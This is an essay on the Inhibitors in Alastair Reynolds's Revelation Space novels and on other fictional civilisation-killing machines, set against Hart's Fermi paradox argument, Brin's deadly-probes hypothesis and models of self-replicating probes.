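# The Inhibitors of Alastair Reynolds's Revelation Space as an Answer to the Fermi Paradox

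## The silent galaxy and Saberhagen's berserkers

The Inhibitors are ancient machines in Alastair Reynolds's Revelation Space novels that destroy species that begin to travel between the stars. Reynolds, a Welsh-born writer who spent more than a decade at the European Space Agency's research centre in the Netherlands, opened the series with *Revelation Space* in 2000 and was still adding to it in 2024. Humans in these books spread into a galaxy full of ruins and nearly empty of living neighbours because the Inhibitors have wiped out earlier civilisations. The SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair* describes the premise as "in a sense, a response to the Fermi Paradox".

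The Fermi paradox is that the galaxy seems likely to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has found an alien signal, ruin or visitor. The galaxy is very old and has an enormous number of stars, many of which probably have planets where life could start. The SF Encyclopedia's *Fermi Paradox* points out that the conflict is between plausibility arguments and a lack of hard evidence, so it is not a true logical paradox.

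The Fermi paradox takes its name from a lunchtime conversation in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The astrophysicist Michael Hart produced the first formal version in 1975, as *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) recounts. Hart concluded that aliens do not exist, but *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) observes that a question about where they are "permits answers other than 'they do not exist'". One such answer is that they did exist and something killed them.

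### Hart's argument

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he labelled Fact A. He reasoned that if other civilisations existed, they would eventually have developed space travel and settled the galaxy, much as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Hart knew this argument was too hasty on its own, and he spent most of the paper arguing against other explanations for Fact A.

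Hart considered whether interstellar travel is too hard, and thought both the time and the fuel were manageable. At a tenth of the speed of light, a one-way trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, takes 88 years. Hart thought travellers could sleep through the voyage, live long enough not to mind it, or raise several generations on board. To estimate the fuel, he started with a ship of mass M, which at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc², and Hart assumed that only a third of this would become kinetic energy. Setting 0.005M equal to 0.007F/3 gives F = 2.14M, so the ship and its fuel together weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. Braking at the far end multiplies the total by 3.14 again. The ship therefore has to leave with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart considered modest.

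Hart also considered the possibility that aliens could come to Earth but have chosen not to. They might prefer contemplation, have destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, or keep the Earth as a kind of wildlife preserve. He replied that such an explanation works only if it holds for every species at every stage of its history, and this argument is the part of his paper that has lasted best. Even if the inhabitants of a planet around Vega had no interest in space in 600,000 BC, their descendants might have felt differently a thousand years later, and so might the inhabitants of every other system. Hart allowed that one or two civilisations might well have died in nuclear wars, but he thought it implausible that all of 10,000 had.

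That leaves the possibility that they are still on their way. Hart imagined humans sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light years, and each colony later sending out expeditions of its own. With no pauses, the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before launching the next ship, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded up and concluded that anyone who set out more than 2 million years ago would have reached us by now. He put the galaxy's age at about 10 billion years, which is 5,000 times as long. For the aliens to still be on their way, the galaxy would have had to go about 10 billion years without a starfaring species and then produce the first one less than 2 million years before humans, which Hart called "a quite remarkable coincidence".

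A visit in the distant past doesn't do much to explain the absence of aliens either. If they came 50 million years ago and left, we would still need to explain why none have come since and stayed.

Hart concluded that humans are probably the first civilisation in the galaxy, but admitted that he did not know why. Later writers use the term "Great Filter" for whatever step or steps make it so unlikely that lifeless matter becomes a civilisation spreading visibly through space.

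### Why self-replicating probes make it worse

Hart's argument concerns settlers, who need somewhere to live and a reason to move on. A critic can dispute either condition. Suitable planets may be scarce, or colonies may lose interest in expanding after a few generations, leaving large regions empty, with Earth in one of them.

A self-replicating probe, an unmanned spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to further stars, gets around most of this. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of machines that reproduce. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a design that would take about 1,000 years per generation if the space and manufacturing technology of the time improved roughly tenfold. In the same year the physicist Frank Tipler added such machines to Hart's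 argument. According to Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Tipler wanted to avoid the fragility of humanoid colonists and the cost of keeping them alive.

This saves a great deal, because a civilisation needs to build only enough probes to be confident that one will copy itself in another system. In a passage quoted by the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, Tipler wrote that exploration then proceeds "with no further expense to the original species". He allowed 300 million years to fill the galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years from the early literature. These figures are longer than Hart's, but even the longest is 3 per cent of the age he gave for the galaxy.

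The objections about settlers are also weaker when applied to probes. Kipping (2026) argues in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that a shortage of good planets should hold a machine back much less, because it has little use for a pleasant climate. Its builders don't have to stay interested or even alive, so one launch by one species at any time in the last few billion years would be enough.

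The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who replied to Tipler in 1983, thought that no sensible civilisation would build such probes. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, they considered the probes inherently dangerous and impossible to control. They may well be right about the danger, but Hart had already attacked this kind of claim, since a single reckless civilisation would disprove it.

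Kipping has since calculated how rare the exceptions would have to be across the whole universe, allowing for cosmic expansion. In his model, a wave of machines, or of anything else that spreads and leaves no room for observers, travels outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. If such waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. The model is deliberately crude, with only three adjustable quantities, and it assumes that a wave never stops, but the estimate could be wrong by a large factor and launches would still have to be rare.

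### Saberhagen's berserkers

In early summer 1962, more than a decade before Hart's paper, Fred Saberhagen was a new writer in Chicago trying to finish a story about checkers. He had thought of a way to make a game-playing computer out of a board, a few small boxes and some coloured beads. He had set the story in space without much reflection, and his hero still had no enemy to defeat. Saberhagen recalled in *The Berserker Story* (1977) that he made one up on the spot and typed out a description.

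The editor Frederik Pohl bought the story for the magazine *If* and printed it in January 1963 as "Fortress Ship". He liked the enemy better than the checkers game and asked for more berserker stories. The series continued through the novel *Rogue Berserker* in 2005.

The enemy in Saberhagen's (1963) story, later titled *Without a Thought*, is an enormous armed spacecraft with nothing alive aboard, "set by its long-dead masters to destroy anything that lived". It can reduce the surface of an inhabited planet to dust and steam in two days. Its makers built it to act unpredictably so that no opponent could work out its tactics, and in the series the decay of radioactive atoms supplies the randomness. Human characters call such a machine a berserker, after the frenzied warriors of Norse legend. The word is now the general term for a machine that seeks out and destroys life or civilisations without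 further orders.

The first story attributes the machines to a forgotten war between unknown empires. Later ones fill in the history. A species now known only as the Builders was fighting a rival, the Red Race, at about the time of the Old Stone Age on Earth. The Builders made the berserkers as an ultimate weapon, and the weapon worked. But the Builders had either failed to exempt themselves from attack or lost the exemption through some malfunction, and the berserkers wiped them out soon after the Red Race. (Saberhagen later softened this a little: in *Berserker Kill*, from 1993, a few Builders turn up alive in suspended animation.)

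Berserkers reproduce, though not quite as Tipler's probes do. In the stories they have hidden automated bases, some as large as asteroids, where they repair and improve themselves and build new machines. Many of the big ships also carry factories that make scouts and foot soldiers. A surviving base can therefore replace a destroyed fleet. This also suited Saberhagen, who had already made sure the berserkers could recover "as briskly as dandelions" when Pohl worried that a 1965 story had killed them off and ended the series.

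Berserkers target all life, whether or not it has developed technology. The clearest statement of this comes in "Some Events at the Templar Radiant" (1979), which the publisher Baen has put online. A scientist named Sabel wires up the remains of a damaged berserker in his laboratory and questions it about old astronomical observations. It tells him that life is to be destroyed, which Sabel recognises as the basic command in all berserkers. Then it offers to trade information for lives. Sabel fetches a laboratory animal, but the machine refuses it because it is not human. Berserkers can thus bargain and rank their victims, and they even spare human collaborators, known as "goodlife", for as long as they are useful, but the command to destroy life stays fixed.

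The berserkers go on after their makers are gone because nothing in their instructions depended on the makers. Nobody is left with the authority to tell them that the war is over. Sabel suspects that an override once existed, because the Builders must sometimes have needed to test and repair their own weapons safely. If so, the knowledge of it mostly died with them. Saberhagen (1980), in *The Berserker Series*, described the idea as a killer machine "going on with its programmed task long after its living creators have been destroyed", and he never claimed to be the first to use it. He pointed to Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" from 1948, in which, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers*, the threat is also a relic of an old interstellar war.

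Saberhagen did not present this as a solution to the Fermi paradox. His galaxy has scores of planets settled from Earth and, as he put it, an occasional alien race when he needed one, so it isn't silent. The war is also too recent. Fighting in the Old Stone Age might explain why the neighbours have gone quiet recently, but Hart's settlers had billions of years before that to arrive.

Other people saw that Saberhagen's idea could explain why the galaxy is silent. Their proposal, that such machines destroy civilisations, is called the berserker hypothesis. If the war happened early enough and the machines spread far enough, the hypothesis avoids Hart's best objection. Hart rejected explanations such as contemplation or nuclear suicide because they required every species to behave in the same way. The berserker hypothesis requires only one species to do anything unusual, because its machines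 impose the same fate on all the rest.

The machines need not begin as weapons. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes harmless explorers that pick up copying errors over many generations until some turn destructive.

The hypothesis required one change to the stories. The Earth has had life for most of its 4.5 billion years, so machines that killed everything living, and had been at work long enough to explain the silence, should have reached it well before there were humans. When the physicist and novelist David Brin reviewed the scientific debate in 1983, he described Saberhagen's scenario as one in which species die shortly after they discover radio. With this trigger, unlike the one in the fiction, a planet could have life for billions of years without being attacked.

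### Benford's Watchers and Bear's killers

Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and novelist, built a plot around a trigger of this kind in *Across the Sea of Suns* (1984). A human expedition reaches a nearby red dwarf star in 2061 and finds a planet of nomads who broadcast radio signals from organs in their bodies. A satellite at least a million years old orbits the planet. The nomads once had a technological civilisation, but machines detected it, flattened the cities from orbit and cracked the planet's crust. The satellite, which the scientist Nigel Walmsley calls a Watcher, stayed behind to prevent a recovery.

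But the Watcher responds only to advanced technology and ignores the natural features of organisms. The survivors therefore re-engineered their bodies, with silicon and transistors for nerves, and could then transmit freely. The expedition finds a Watcher around another star, over a moon where a much-reduced civilisation survives under ten kilometres of ice. This Watcher can keep the inhabitants off the surface but cannot reach them below it.

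As far as Walmsley can tell, Benford's machines are a civilisation in their own right, sent by nobody in particular, that systematically destroys or guards the planets where organic life exists. Saberhagen's berserkers, by contrast, are still carrying out somebody else's orders. Benford's machines are also subtler. They drop hostile sea creatures into the Earth's oceans and let the superpowers blame one another until the humans fight a nuclear war. The Earth had escaped attention until then only because an alien ship, now a wreck on the Moon, had destroyed the Watcher assigned to it.

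The novel offers the machines as a reason for the silence, though most of the crew reject the idea at first. They think the Watchers are weapons left over from biological species that killed themselves, which is close to the self-destruction hypothesis that Hart dismissed nine years earlier. The living civilisation under the ice supports Walmsley's view, since its people had plainly not killed themselves. Universe Today treats Benford's series, along with Saberhagen's, as one of the works that shaped the berserker hypothesis.

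In Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), self-replicating machines deceive the people of Earth and then destroy the planet. Their purpose, more calculated than that of the berserkers, is to eliminate any potential threat to their creators, who may have died long ago. They target a species for what it might become, even if it has never attacked anyone or left its home planet. Such machines would leave the galaxy quiet, since the species most likely to survive would be those they had not yet noticed.

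The SF Encyclopedia lists the Inhibitors, along with Benford's and Bear's machines, among the descendants of Saberhagen's berserkers. This is a critic's grouping, and the resemblance is not evidence that Reynolds took the idea from Saberhagen, Benford or Bear. The entry also notes that the Inhibitors, unlike the berserkers, follow a very long-term plan that "may even be ultimately benevolent".

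## How the Inhibitors work and what they are for

Reynolds doesn't seem to have set out to answer the Fermi paradox. John Knych's interview *Alastair Reynolds* opens with the guess that the Inhibitors, as a response to the paradox, were one of two ideas behind the first novel. Reynolds replied that "there wasn't really much of a plan". In about 1986, as a student in Newcastle, he started a novella for a competition. It grew too long to enter and he never finished it, but it already had a dead alien race, archaeologists in space and a neutron star that was really a supercomputer. He then attempted a novel, but dropped it after an editor told him he wasn't ready. He started over in about 1992, finished a draft in early 1994, lost interest, and came back to it in 1997 while he was unemployed. He wanted to combine 1980s cyberpunk with space opera on a galactic scale and keep everything slower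 than light, because he wanted to read such a book and didn't know of one.

Reynolds's list of what was in the novella doesn't mention machines that kill civilisations, though he was only giving examples, so they may have been there too. But a story about archaeologists digging up a dead species needs something to have killed it, and Reynolds may plausibly have invented the ruins before deciding what that was.

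Reynolds has not stuck to one explanation either. According to Fandom's *Alastair Reynolds*, his separate novel *Pushing Ice* answers the paradox differently, by making intelligent life extremely scarce. He described the Revelation Space books to Knych as messy and inconsistent, and said he had never meant them to build towards a conclusion. The Inhibitors' motive does change between the first book and the second.

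### The Dawn War and the lures

The history begins about a billion years ago with the Dawn War, which the galaxy's first starfaring civilisations fought over scarce resources. The combatants used whole star clusters as weapons, according to Kara.Reviews' review of *Revelation Space* (2000), and most intelligent species died. In the novel, a soldier named Ana Khouri learns about the war from a simulation that plays inside her head.

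The Inhibitors came out of this war. Place (2005), in *The Grand Inquisitor*, quotes a passage from the first novel in which the survivors "seeded the galaxy with machines". The survivors were part machine by then. The fan guide *Absolution Gap (spoilers!)*, which gives chapter references for most of its claims, draws a fuller history from *Redemption Ark* (2002), where the Inhibitors start as warm-blooded land animals with spines and end as entirely machine. They seem to have become their own weapons, unlike Saberhagen's Builders, who were killed by theirs.

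In the first novel, the Inhibitors have left devices next to curiosities that a species new to space travel would want to inspect, and they wait for someone to come and look. This lets them watch the galaxy without patrolling every star. A species that reaches a device has shown that it can cross space, and the machines have not had to search for it. The method also suits the novels because, as the SF Encyclopedia notes, the unlocking of ancient artefacts drives their plots.

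It is less clear when the machines act. They let life evolve and even build cities, although in the passage Place quotes they watch for "the emergence of life", which taken literally would make them berserkers. Kara.Reviews puts the threshold at spaceflight, and the fan guide puts it at interstellar travel. Interstellar travel fits humans better, since they settle several other systems before anything attacks them.

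In later books, the machines have other ways to notice a species. In *Redemption Ark*, the Conjoiners, a human faction whose minds are linked by implants, stop building starship engines after a warning from the future, received through an experiment called Exordium, that the Inhibitors can detect the engines. By *Inhibitor Phase* (2021), according to SelfAwarePatterns (2021), the machines can pick out almost anything in space that is warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Every inhabited ship or station is warmer than that.

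The Inhibitors need lures despite their good senses, most likely because most of the machines are dormant most of the time. A lure can sit beside a neutron star for a million years while everything else is inactive.

### Two attacks on Resurgam

The planet Resurgam, which orbits the star Delta Pavonis, goes through the whole process twice. The first victims were the Amarantin, a bird-like species who died 990,000 years before the story begins, according to SuperSummary's *Revelation Space*, or 900,000 according to the Goodreads blurb. According to Wikipedia's *Races in Revelation Space*, a group of Amarantin called the Banished had learned to travel in space and accidentally set off one of the Inhibitors' devices. A huge flare from the star then killed the Amarantin on Resurgam, including all those who had never left the planet.

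A few of the Banished escaped. Some sealed themselves inside Shrouds, regions of space they had warped so severely that almost nothing could get in. Other Amarantin hid in Hades, which looks like a neutron star near Resurgam but is a computer built by a civilisation older than the Inhibitors.

The Amarantin in the Shrouds could not tell whether the Inhibitors were still working, and coming out to check might kill them. They decided to test the machines on another species. If that species set off a device and the Inhibitors came, the Amarantin would stay where they were, and if nothing came, they could leave.

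Dan Sylveste is a human archaeologist who is excavating Resurgam in 2551 to learn what the Amarantin did wrong, so that humans can avoid doing it. A fragment of an Amarantin mind, called Sun Stealer, has got into the computers of the starship that later carries him, and it steers him towards Cerberus, a world orbiting Hades. Wikipedia's *Revelation Space* explains that aliens built Cerberus to stop others from reaching the Inhibitor device at its centre, and it has already destroyed one human ship that came too close. Sylveste takes this as a reason to look inside, and has the crew drive a weapon through the crust. He climbs down through a series of shells and finds a rotating, jewel-like object.

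Sun Stealer could have sent an empty spacesuit, but the device "will only respond to organic life", according to a line from the novel quoted by SuperSummary. The device would have classed the suit as a thinking machine. The lure therefore needs a living visitor, and Sylveste goes there out of curiosity. When he understands why Sun Stealer wanted him there, he sets off the antimatter hidden in his artificial eyes, destroying the device and himself.

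This does not save the colony. The Inhibitors have arrived at Delta Pavonis by the time of *Redemption Ark*, some decades later. According to Wikipedia's article on the races, the individual machines are not conscious, but enough of them can combine into a conscious overseer, which then runs the operation. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Alastair Reynolds* quotes a sentence in which this overseer knows of "the previous cleansing", that of the Amarantin.

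The machines first take apart several rocky moons and move the material to Roc, a gas giant in the same system. They then use matter from Roc to build a device that bores through the star's outer layers to the core. The escaping radiation incinerates Resurgam. Ilia Volyova, one of the starship's officers, attacks the machines with some of the most powerful weapons humans have ever made, but the attack makes no difference.

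This is a violent but slow and very visible way to kill a colony of 200,000 people. Saberhagen's first berserker needed two days to kill off a planet, while the Inhibitors take long enough that Volyova and her allies can get a large part of the population onto a ship. According to Wikipedia's article, the Inhibitors regard destroying a whole system as a moral defeat and would rather leave its worlds able to support life. The humans call them wolves because they lurk in the dark between the stars and attack in packs.

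### Two reasons for the killing

In *Revelation Space*, the Inhibitors aim to prevent another Dawn War. If starfaring species fight over the galaxy and can kill nearly everything in it, then a galaxy without them is safe from such wars.

Kara.Reviews objects that the novel never really explains why anyone would adopt this aim. The objection is a good one, because exterminating civilisations to stop them exterminating one another is an odd way to protect them. The reviewer guesses that the machines are protecting species that have not yet reached space, which would otherwise die when their neighbours started using stars as weapons. That would at least make the policy coherent, since each species would get its time on its own planet before the machines exterminated it.

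The reason involving Andromeda first appears in *Redemption Ark*. The Inhibitors have worked out that the Milky Way will collide with the Andromeda galaxy in about 3 billion years. They expect this to do enormous damage to the galaxy's capacity for life, which they plan to limit by moving stars and planets. They think that many independent species would never cooperate on such a project and would wreck it, so intelligent life has to stay small and local, ideally confined to single planetary systems, until the crisis has passed. On this account, the machines want to postpone the spread of intelligence, not end it for good.

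The two reasons fit together because the Dawn War is evidence that starfaring species don't cooperate, and the collision would require them to. But a reader of the first book learns only about the war.

Some of this account comes from the Inhibitors. They had captured Galiana, the founder of the Conjoiners, on an expedition into deep space, killed her crew and kept control of her mind. They speak through her to Nevil Clavain, an old soldier and her former lover, and ask him to stop resisting. He refuses, and he doubts that the catastrophe is coming. The Inhibitors also aren't very reliable witnesses, since they are speaking through a hostage. Readers have somewhat more reason to believe the story, because Reynolds also tells it in narration that Clavain never sees.

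### Would the collision justify it?

If the two galaxies do merge, astronomers expect very few stars or planets to hit each other, if any, because galaxies are mostly empty. With the Sun scaled down to a ball four centimetres across, the nearest star would be more than a thousand kilometres away.

A merger also poses less direct dangers. It can squeeze clouds of gas into bursts of star formation, and the largest new stars explode within a few million years. Gas may also fall towards the black holes at the galaxies' centres and make their surroundings much brighter. These effects could badly harm some inhabited planets, but it is harder to see how they would threaten life across most of the galaxy. The Inhibitors have already been suppressing civilisations for a billion years and intend to go on for another three, so their policy is justified only if the collision would be worse than the loss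 of every starfaring civilisation in all that time.

The collision is also less certain than it looked when Reynolds wrote. A 2019 analysis of data from the Gaia spacecraft put it about 4.5 billion years away. In *No certainty of a Milky Way–Andromeda collision*, Till Sawala and colleagues (2025) modelled the motions of the two galaxies and their largest neighbours, allowing for measurement errors. They found a close to 50 per cent chance that the Milky Way and Andromeda will not merge in the next 10 billion years. The result depends heavily on the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small companion of the Milky Way whose pull makes a merger less likely.

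Reynolds could not have known this in 2002, and he has said he puts story ahead of science, within reason. Machines that can bore through a star presumably have better measurements than human astronomers. But they made their forecast in the distant past, and work by Sawala and colleagues shows how sensitive such a forecast is to small errors. Clavain's doubts look more sensible now than when the book came out.

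Even if the danger is real, it isn't obvious that anyone has to die. The plan requires only that other species don't interfere. The Inhibitors can talk, as they show when they ask Clavain to stand down, so they could in principle explain the problem to each new species and ask it to stay at home or help.

The best reply on the Inhibitors' behalf borrows from Hart, who argued that a species is unlikely to keep the same attitude to space travel for hundreds of thousands of years. A promise to the Inhibitors would have to hold for 3 billion years, and some generation would break it. This is a strong argument against relying on promises, but it only justifies guarding a species and, if necessary, destroying its ships. Benford's Watchers kept a civilisation penned under the ice of its moon without exterminating it.

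### How the system breaks down

The Inhibitors were once gentler, and *Redemption Ark* links their brutality to their age. According to Hachette's description of the novel, the machines are starting to fail after hundreds of millions of years. They now find civilisations later, when a species has already spread, and a species in a dozen systems is much harder to confine than one that has barely left its planet. So they resort to extinction more often. Clavain suspects that they were never meant to be this destructive. If he is right, they kill more because they arrive late than because of the Andromeda collision, and humans got as far as they did only because the machines were slow.

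Some species had escaped the Inhibitors even when the machines worked better. The Grubs, a worm-like species hundreds of millions of years old, hide in deep space, as do the more powerful Nestbuilders, about whom humans know very little. These hidden species cause part of the silence in Reynolds's galaxy by killing other species. According to the fan guide, the Grubs and others exterminate species that draw too much of the Inhibitors' attention, presumably because the machines might find the neighbours as well. In *Absolution Gap* (2003), characters investigating the ruins of a species called the Scuttlers at first blame the Inhibitors, but the killers turn out to be the Nestbuilders, who objected to the Scuttlers' attempt to contact beings from another universe.

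The Inhibitors nearly wipe out humanity. By 2698 they have overrun Yellowstone, the richest human system. In *Inhibitor Phase*, set roughly a century later, the remaining people live in small concealed settlements. SciFi Mind describes the Inhibitors, also called wolves, as swarms of black cubes. A few survivors contact the Nestbuilders and obtain weapons that work against the machines. Reynolds had revealed the outcome eighteen years earlier, in the epilogue to *Absolution Gap*. The Nestbuilders advised humans to hide between the stars as they did, but the humans instead used the weapons to drive the Inhibitors out of their part of the galaxy.

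About four centuries of prosperity follow, and then the Greenfly spread. These are human-made, self-replicating machines meant for terraforming, or making worlds habitable. They break up every planet in a system, even if it is inhabited, and rebuild the material as a vast cloud of habitats full of vegetation. The Inhibitors had kept the Greenfly in check. With the Inhibitors gone, nothing the humans or the Nestbuilders try will stop the Greenfly.

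The Greenfly are the strongest point in the Inhibitors' favour anywhere in the series, and they have nothing to do with Andromeda. The Inhibitors believed that a starfaring species, left alone, would sooner or later damage the galaxy for everyone else, and humans did so within a few hundred years of defeating them. It doesn't follow that humans deserved extermination. The fan guide suggests that they could have offered the Inhibitors a truce in return for dealing with the Greenfly, which the machines might well have accepted.

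Reynolds introduced the Greenfly before the Inhibitors' first novel, in the story "Galactic North" (1999). The story runs to about the year 40,000 and ends with humans abandoning the Milky Way. He considers this fairly optimistic, since humanity survives and has thousands of good years first. The Greenfly also make the galaxy look very different from the one astronomers observe. In the epilogue to *Absolution Gap*, a woman on a planet that humans are evacuating magnifies a star in the night sky and sees that it has turned green.

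## Could such machines keep a galaxy silent?

The berserker hypothesis entered the scientific literature largely through David Brin's 1983 review, *The Great Silence*. In a passage quoted by Universe Today, Brin imagined many civilisations sending out self-replicating probes with friendly messages. One in every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these civilisations might be paranoid, and would add bombs to its probes and program them to home in on any unfamiliar radio source. "It need only happen once", Brin wrote, for this to become the settled condition of the galaxy. Every later civilisation would die soon after discovering radio, and none would survive long enough to colonise the Earth.

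Brin wanted an explanation to agree with observation and to be "non-exclusive". Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, defines non-exclusivity as a preference for explanations that need only a few independent causes. Nuclear suicide fits this preference poorly because it has to happen separately on every inhabited planet, which is essentially Hart's old objection. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprints Brin's conclusion that only two hypotheses, "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust", fully met both requirements. In the second, waves of settlers ruin the worlds they occupy and leave a region empty until new intelligent species evolve.

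This high rating doesn't mean the machines probably exist. A hypothesis can fit everything we see, need only one cause, and still be false. In *Xenology*, his popular version of the paper, Brin lists the probes among many possibilities and warns that all of them have problems.

Brin's scenario needs somebody paranoid, but Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that ignorance might be enough. He treats first contact as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. If two civilisations know nothing about each other and play only once, both should choose to destroy. The argument depends on there being no later rounds, and it leaves out the risk that a failed attack reveals the attacker's location to a stronger enemy.

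Ćirković calls the deadly-probes hypothesis "particularly disturbing" and cites Reynolds, Saberhagen and Benford among the novelists who have used it. He allows that such probes could come from hostile builders or from a copying error in a peaceful probe. Hostile builders would have to be among the first civilisations in the galaxy, since otherwise another civilisation would have spread through it before the machines existed. He cites estimates that the typical Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, so the builders would have had to start very early.

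Ćirković nevertheless prefers a natural cause, because astronomers have some idea how such a process would work, whereas nobody knows how the probes would behave. Gamma-ray bursts, which are enormous explosions of radiation, might have sterilised much of the galaxy repeatedly until they became rarer, so that all the surviving civilisations are young. But a natural disaster has trouble covering the whole galaxy, while machines can travel to any planets left untouched. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, points out that even an outburst from the galaxy's central black hole would affect life only over distances of about 10,000 light years, and a few untouched planets would be enough to bring the paradox back.

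### Why the Earth is still here

Machines that kill all life, like Saberhagen's, should have sterilised the Earth long ago, even if they were slow. The astronomer Jason Wright calculated that probes spreading at roughly the speed of the Voyager spacecraft would reach every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*.

Brin's radio trigger avoids this problem but creates another, because humans have been broadcasting for about a century and nothing has come. If every star system had a sentry, ours should have acted by now. More distant machines might still be on their way. For each light year of distance, our signal takes one year to reach them, and a machine travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten years to get here. In a century, only machines within about nine light years could have detected our broadcasts and arrived, and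 that range includes only a handful of star systems. According to Universe Today, a 2013 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong found that even slowly replicating machines would have spread far enough to have destroyed humanity already.

The Inhibitors don't have this difficulty, because they attack only species that travel between stars. Humans have not done this, so the Inhibitors would have had no reason to attack us, and our survival is not evidence against them.

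But the silence is not evidence for the Inhibitors either. A young species that has never left its own system would see the same quiet sky whether the galaxy was empty or full of sleeping Inhibitors. The difference would show only when somebody built a starship, which would be expensive and, if the hypothesis is true, would lead the Inhibitors to destroy the builders.

The way the threshold for attack has moved is also suspicious. Saberhagen's machines attack life, Brin's attack civilizations that use radio, and Reynolds's attack those that travel between stars. Each change removes a fact that was awkward for the previous version. Reynolds was writing a novel and could put the threshold wherever he liked, but a scientist would need an independent reason for the choice. Otherwise, if the first human starship came home safely, a defender could move the threshold again, for example by saying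 that the machines wait for the tenth colony.

The Inhibitor hypothesis can be tested to some extent. If astronomers found a billion-year-old civilisation flourishing openly in our galaxy, that would be strong evidence against it. But the same discovery would also refute the claim that we are alone, so failing to make it doesn't help us choose between the two hypotheses.

### How reliable the machines would have to be

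Suppose N species reach the threshold over the history of the galaxy, and the machines stop each one with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none escapes is p^N. Nobody knows either number, so the values below are only illustrative.

| Chance of stopping each species (p) | Chance that none of 1,000 escapes | Chance that none of 10,000 escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% |
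| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 90% |

A machine network that stops 999 species in every 1,000 would probably let at least one of the first 1,000 through. If N species arise, the failure rate has to be well below one in N to keep the galaxy silent with any confidence. So although the berserker hypothesis needs only one cause, that cause has to work every time, which is a version of the problem that Hart raised about nuclear suicide.

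This may be less demanding than it looks, because the machines can try more than once. If each attack has a 90% chance of success and the machines get five independent attempts, a species survives all five with probability 0.1^5, so p is 0.99999. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because a species that has survived one attack knows what is coming and may have spread to more systems by the second.

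A species that escapes may still stay silent. Reynolds's Grubs and Nestbuilders escaped the Inhibitors and then hid, so an astronomer on Earth could not tell them from species the machines had killed. For the Fermi paradox, p should be the chance that a species never becomes visible, which is higher than the chance that it dies.

Complete silence is much more likely if the machines' failures are correlated. With p = 0.999 and N = 1,000 again, and independent failures, one species escapes on average and the chance of complete silence is 37 per cent. If the machines instead share a single possible design fault, with a one in 1,000 chance that it exists and lets every species escape, the average number of escapes is still one, but the chance of complete silence rises to 99.9 per cent. Machines with a common design would probably have common faults, so p^N is likely to understate the chance of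 silence.

The drawback is that a long silence gives less assurance about the future, because a fault that develops with age could appear throughout the network at about the same time. The Inhibitors' decline in *Redemption Ark* is roughly of this kind. Ćirković makes the milder point that if probes malfunction unevenly, they could leave pockets of the galaxy where old civilisations survive.

Including other galaxies makes N much larger. In Kipping's model, waves of expansion cross between galaxies, driven by technology that he deliberately left unspecified, according to Centauri Dreams. If a million galaxies each produced 1,000 starfaring species, N would be a billion, and even machines with p = 0.99999 would miss about 10,000 of them. Any of these might eventually send something here. Guarding a single galaxy would not be enough unless the others were empty for some other reason or had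 their own guards.

### Probes that eat other probes

Scientists have modeled a different kind of killing machine in more mathematical detail. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand discussed the possibility that some self-replicating probes would mutate and start to consume the others for parts. If the mutated probes consumed enough of the others, that might explain why we see no probes.

Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of ordinary probes at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands. In slightly simplified notation, his equations are:

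dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP − departures + arrivals

dP/dt = cRP − mP − departures + arrivals

Ordinary probes copy themselves at rate b until they approach K, the largest number the system can support. Predators destroy them at a rate set by a, turn them into new predators at a rate set by c, and break down at rate m. Forgan placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life and linked each to its neighbours. He started with probes at one star and let both kinds spread. He kept the stars fixed and assumed their raw materials never run out.

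Predators and prey can coexist because the predators have no other food. When the predators eat too many probes, they can't replace their losses, so their numbers fall and the surviving probes multiply again. At a single star with no limit on growth, this cycle repeats endlessly, about once every 8.6 million years. With a limit, the swings shrink until both populations are steady.

This doesn't solve the paradox, because too many probes survive. Forgan's basic run sets b = 0.6, K = 20, a = 1.333, and c and m both to 1. If we ignore travel between stars, the second equation balances when R = m/c = 1, which means 1,000 ordinary probes at a star that could support 20,000. The predators reduce the population by 95 per cent, but Tipler's argument requires only one probe in the Solar System, and the model leaves 1,000, along with about 430 predators.

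Forgan varied the copying rates, the limits and the flow of probes between stars, and large numbers survived in every case. When the probes travelled very little, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle but reached similar totals.

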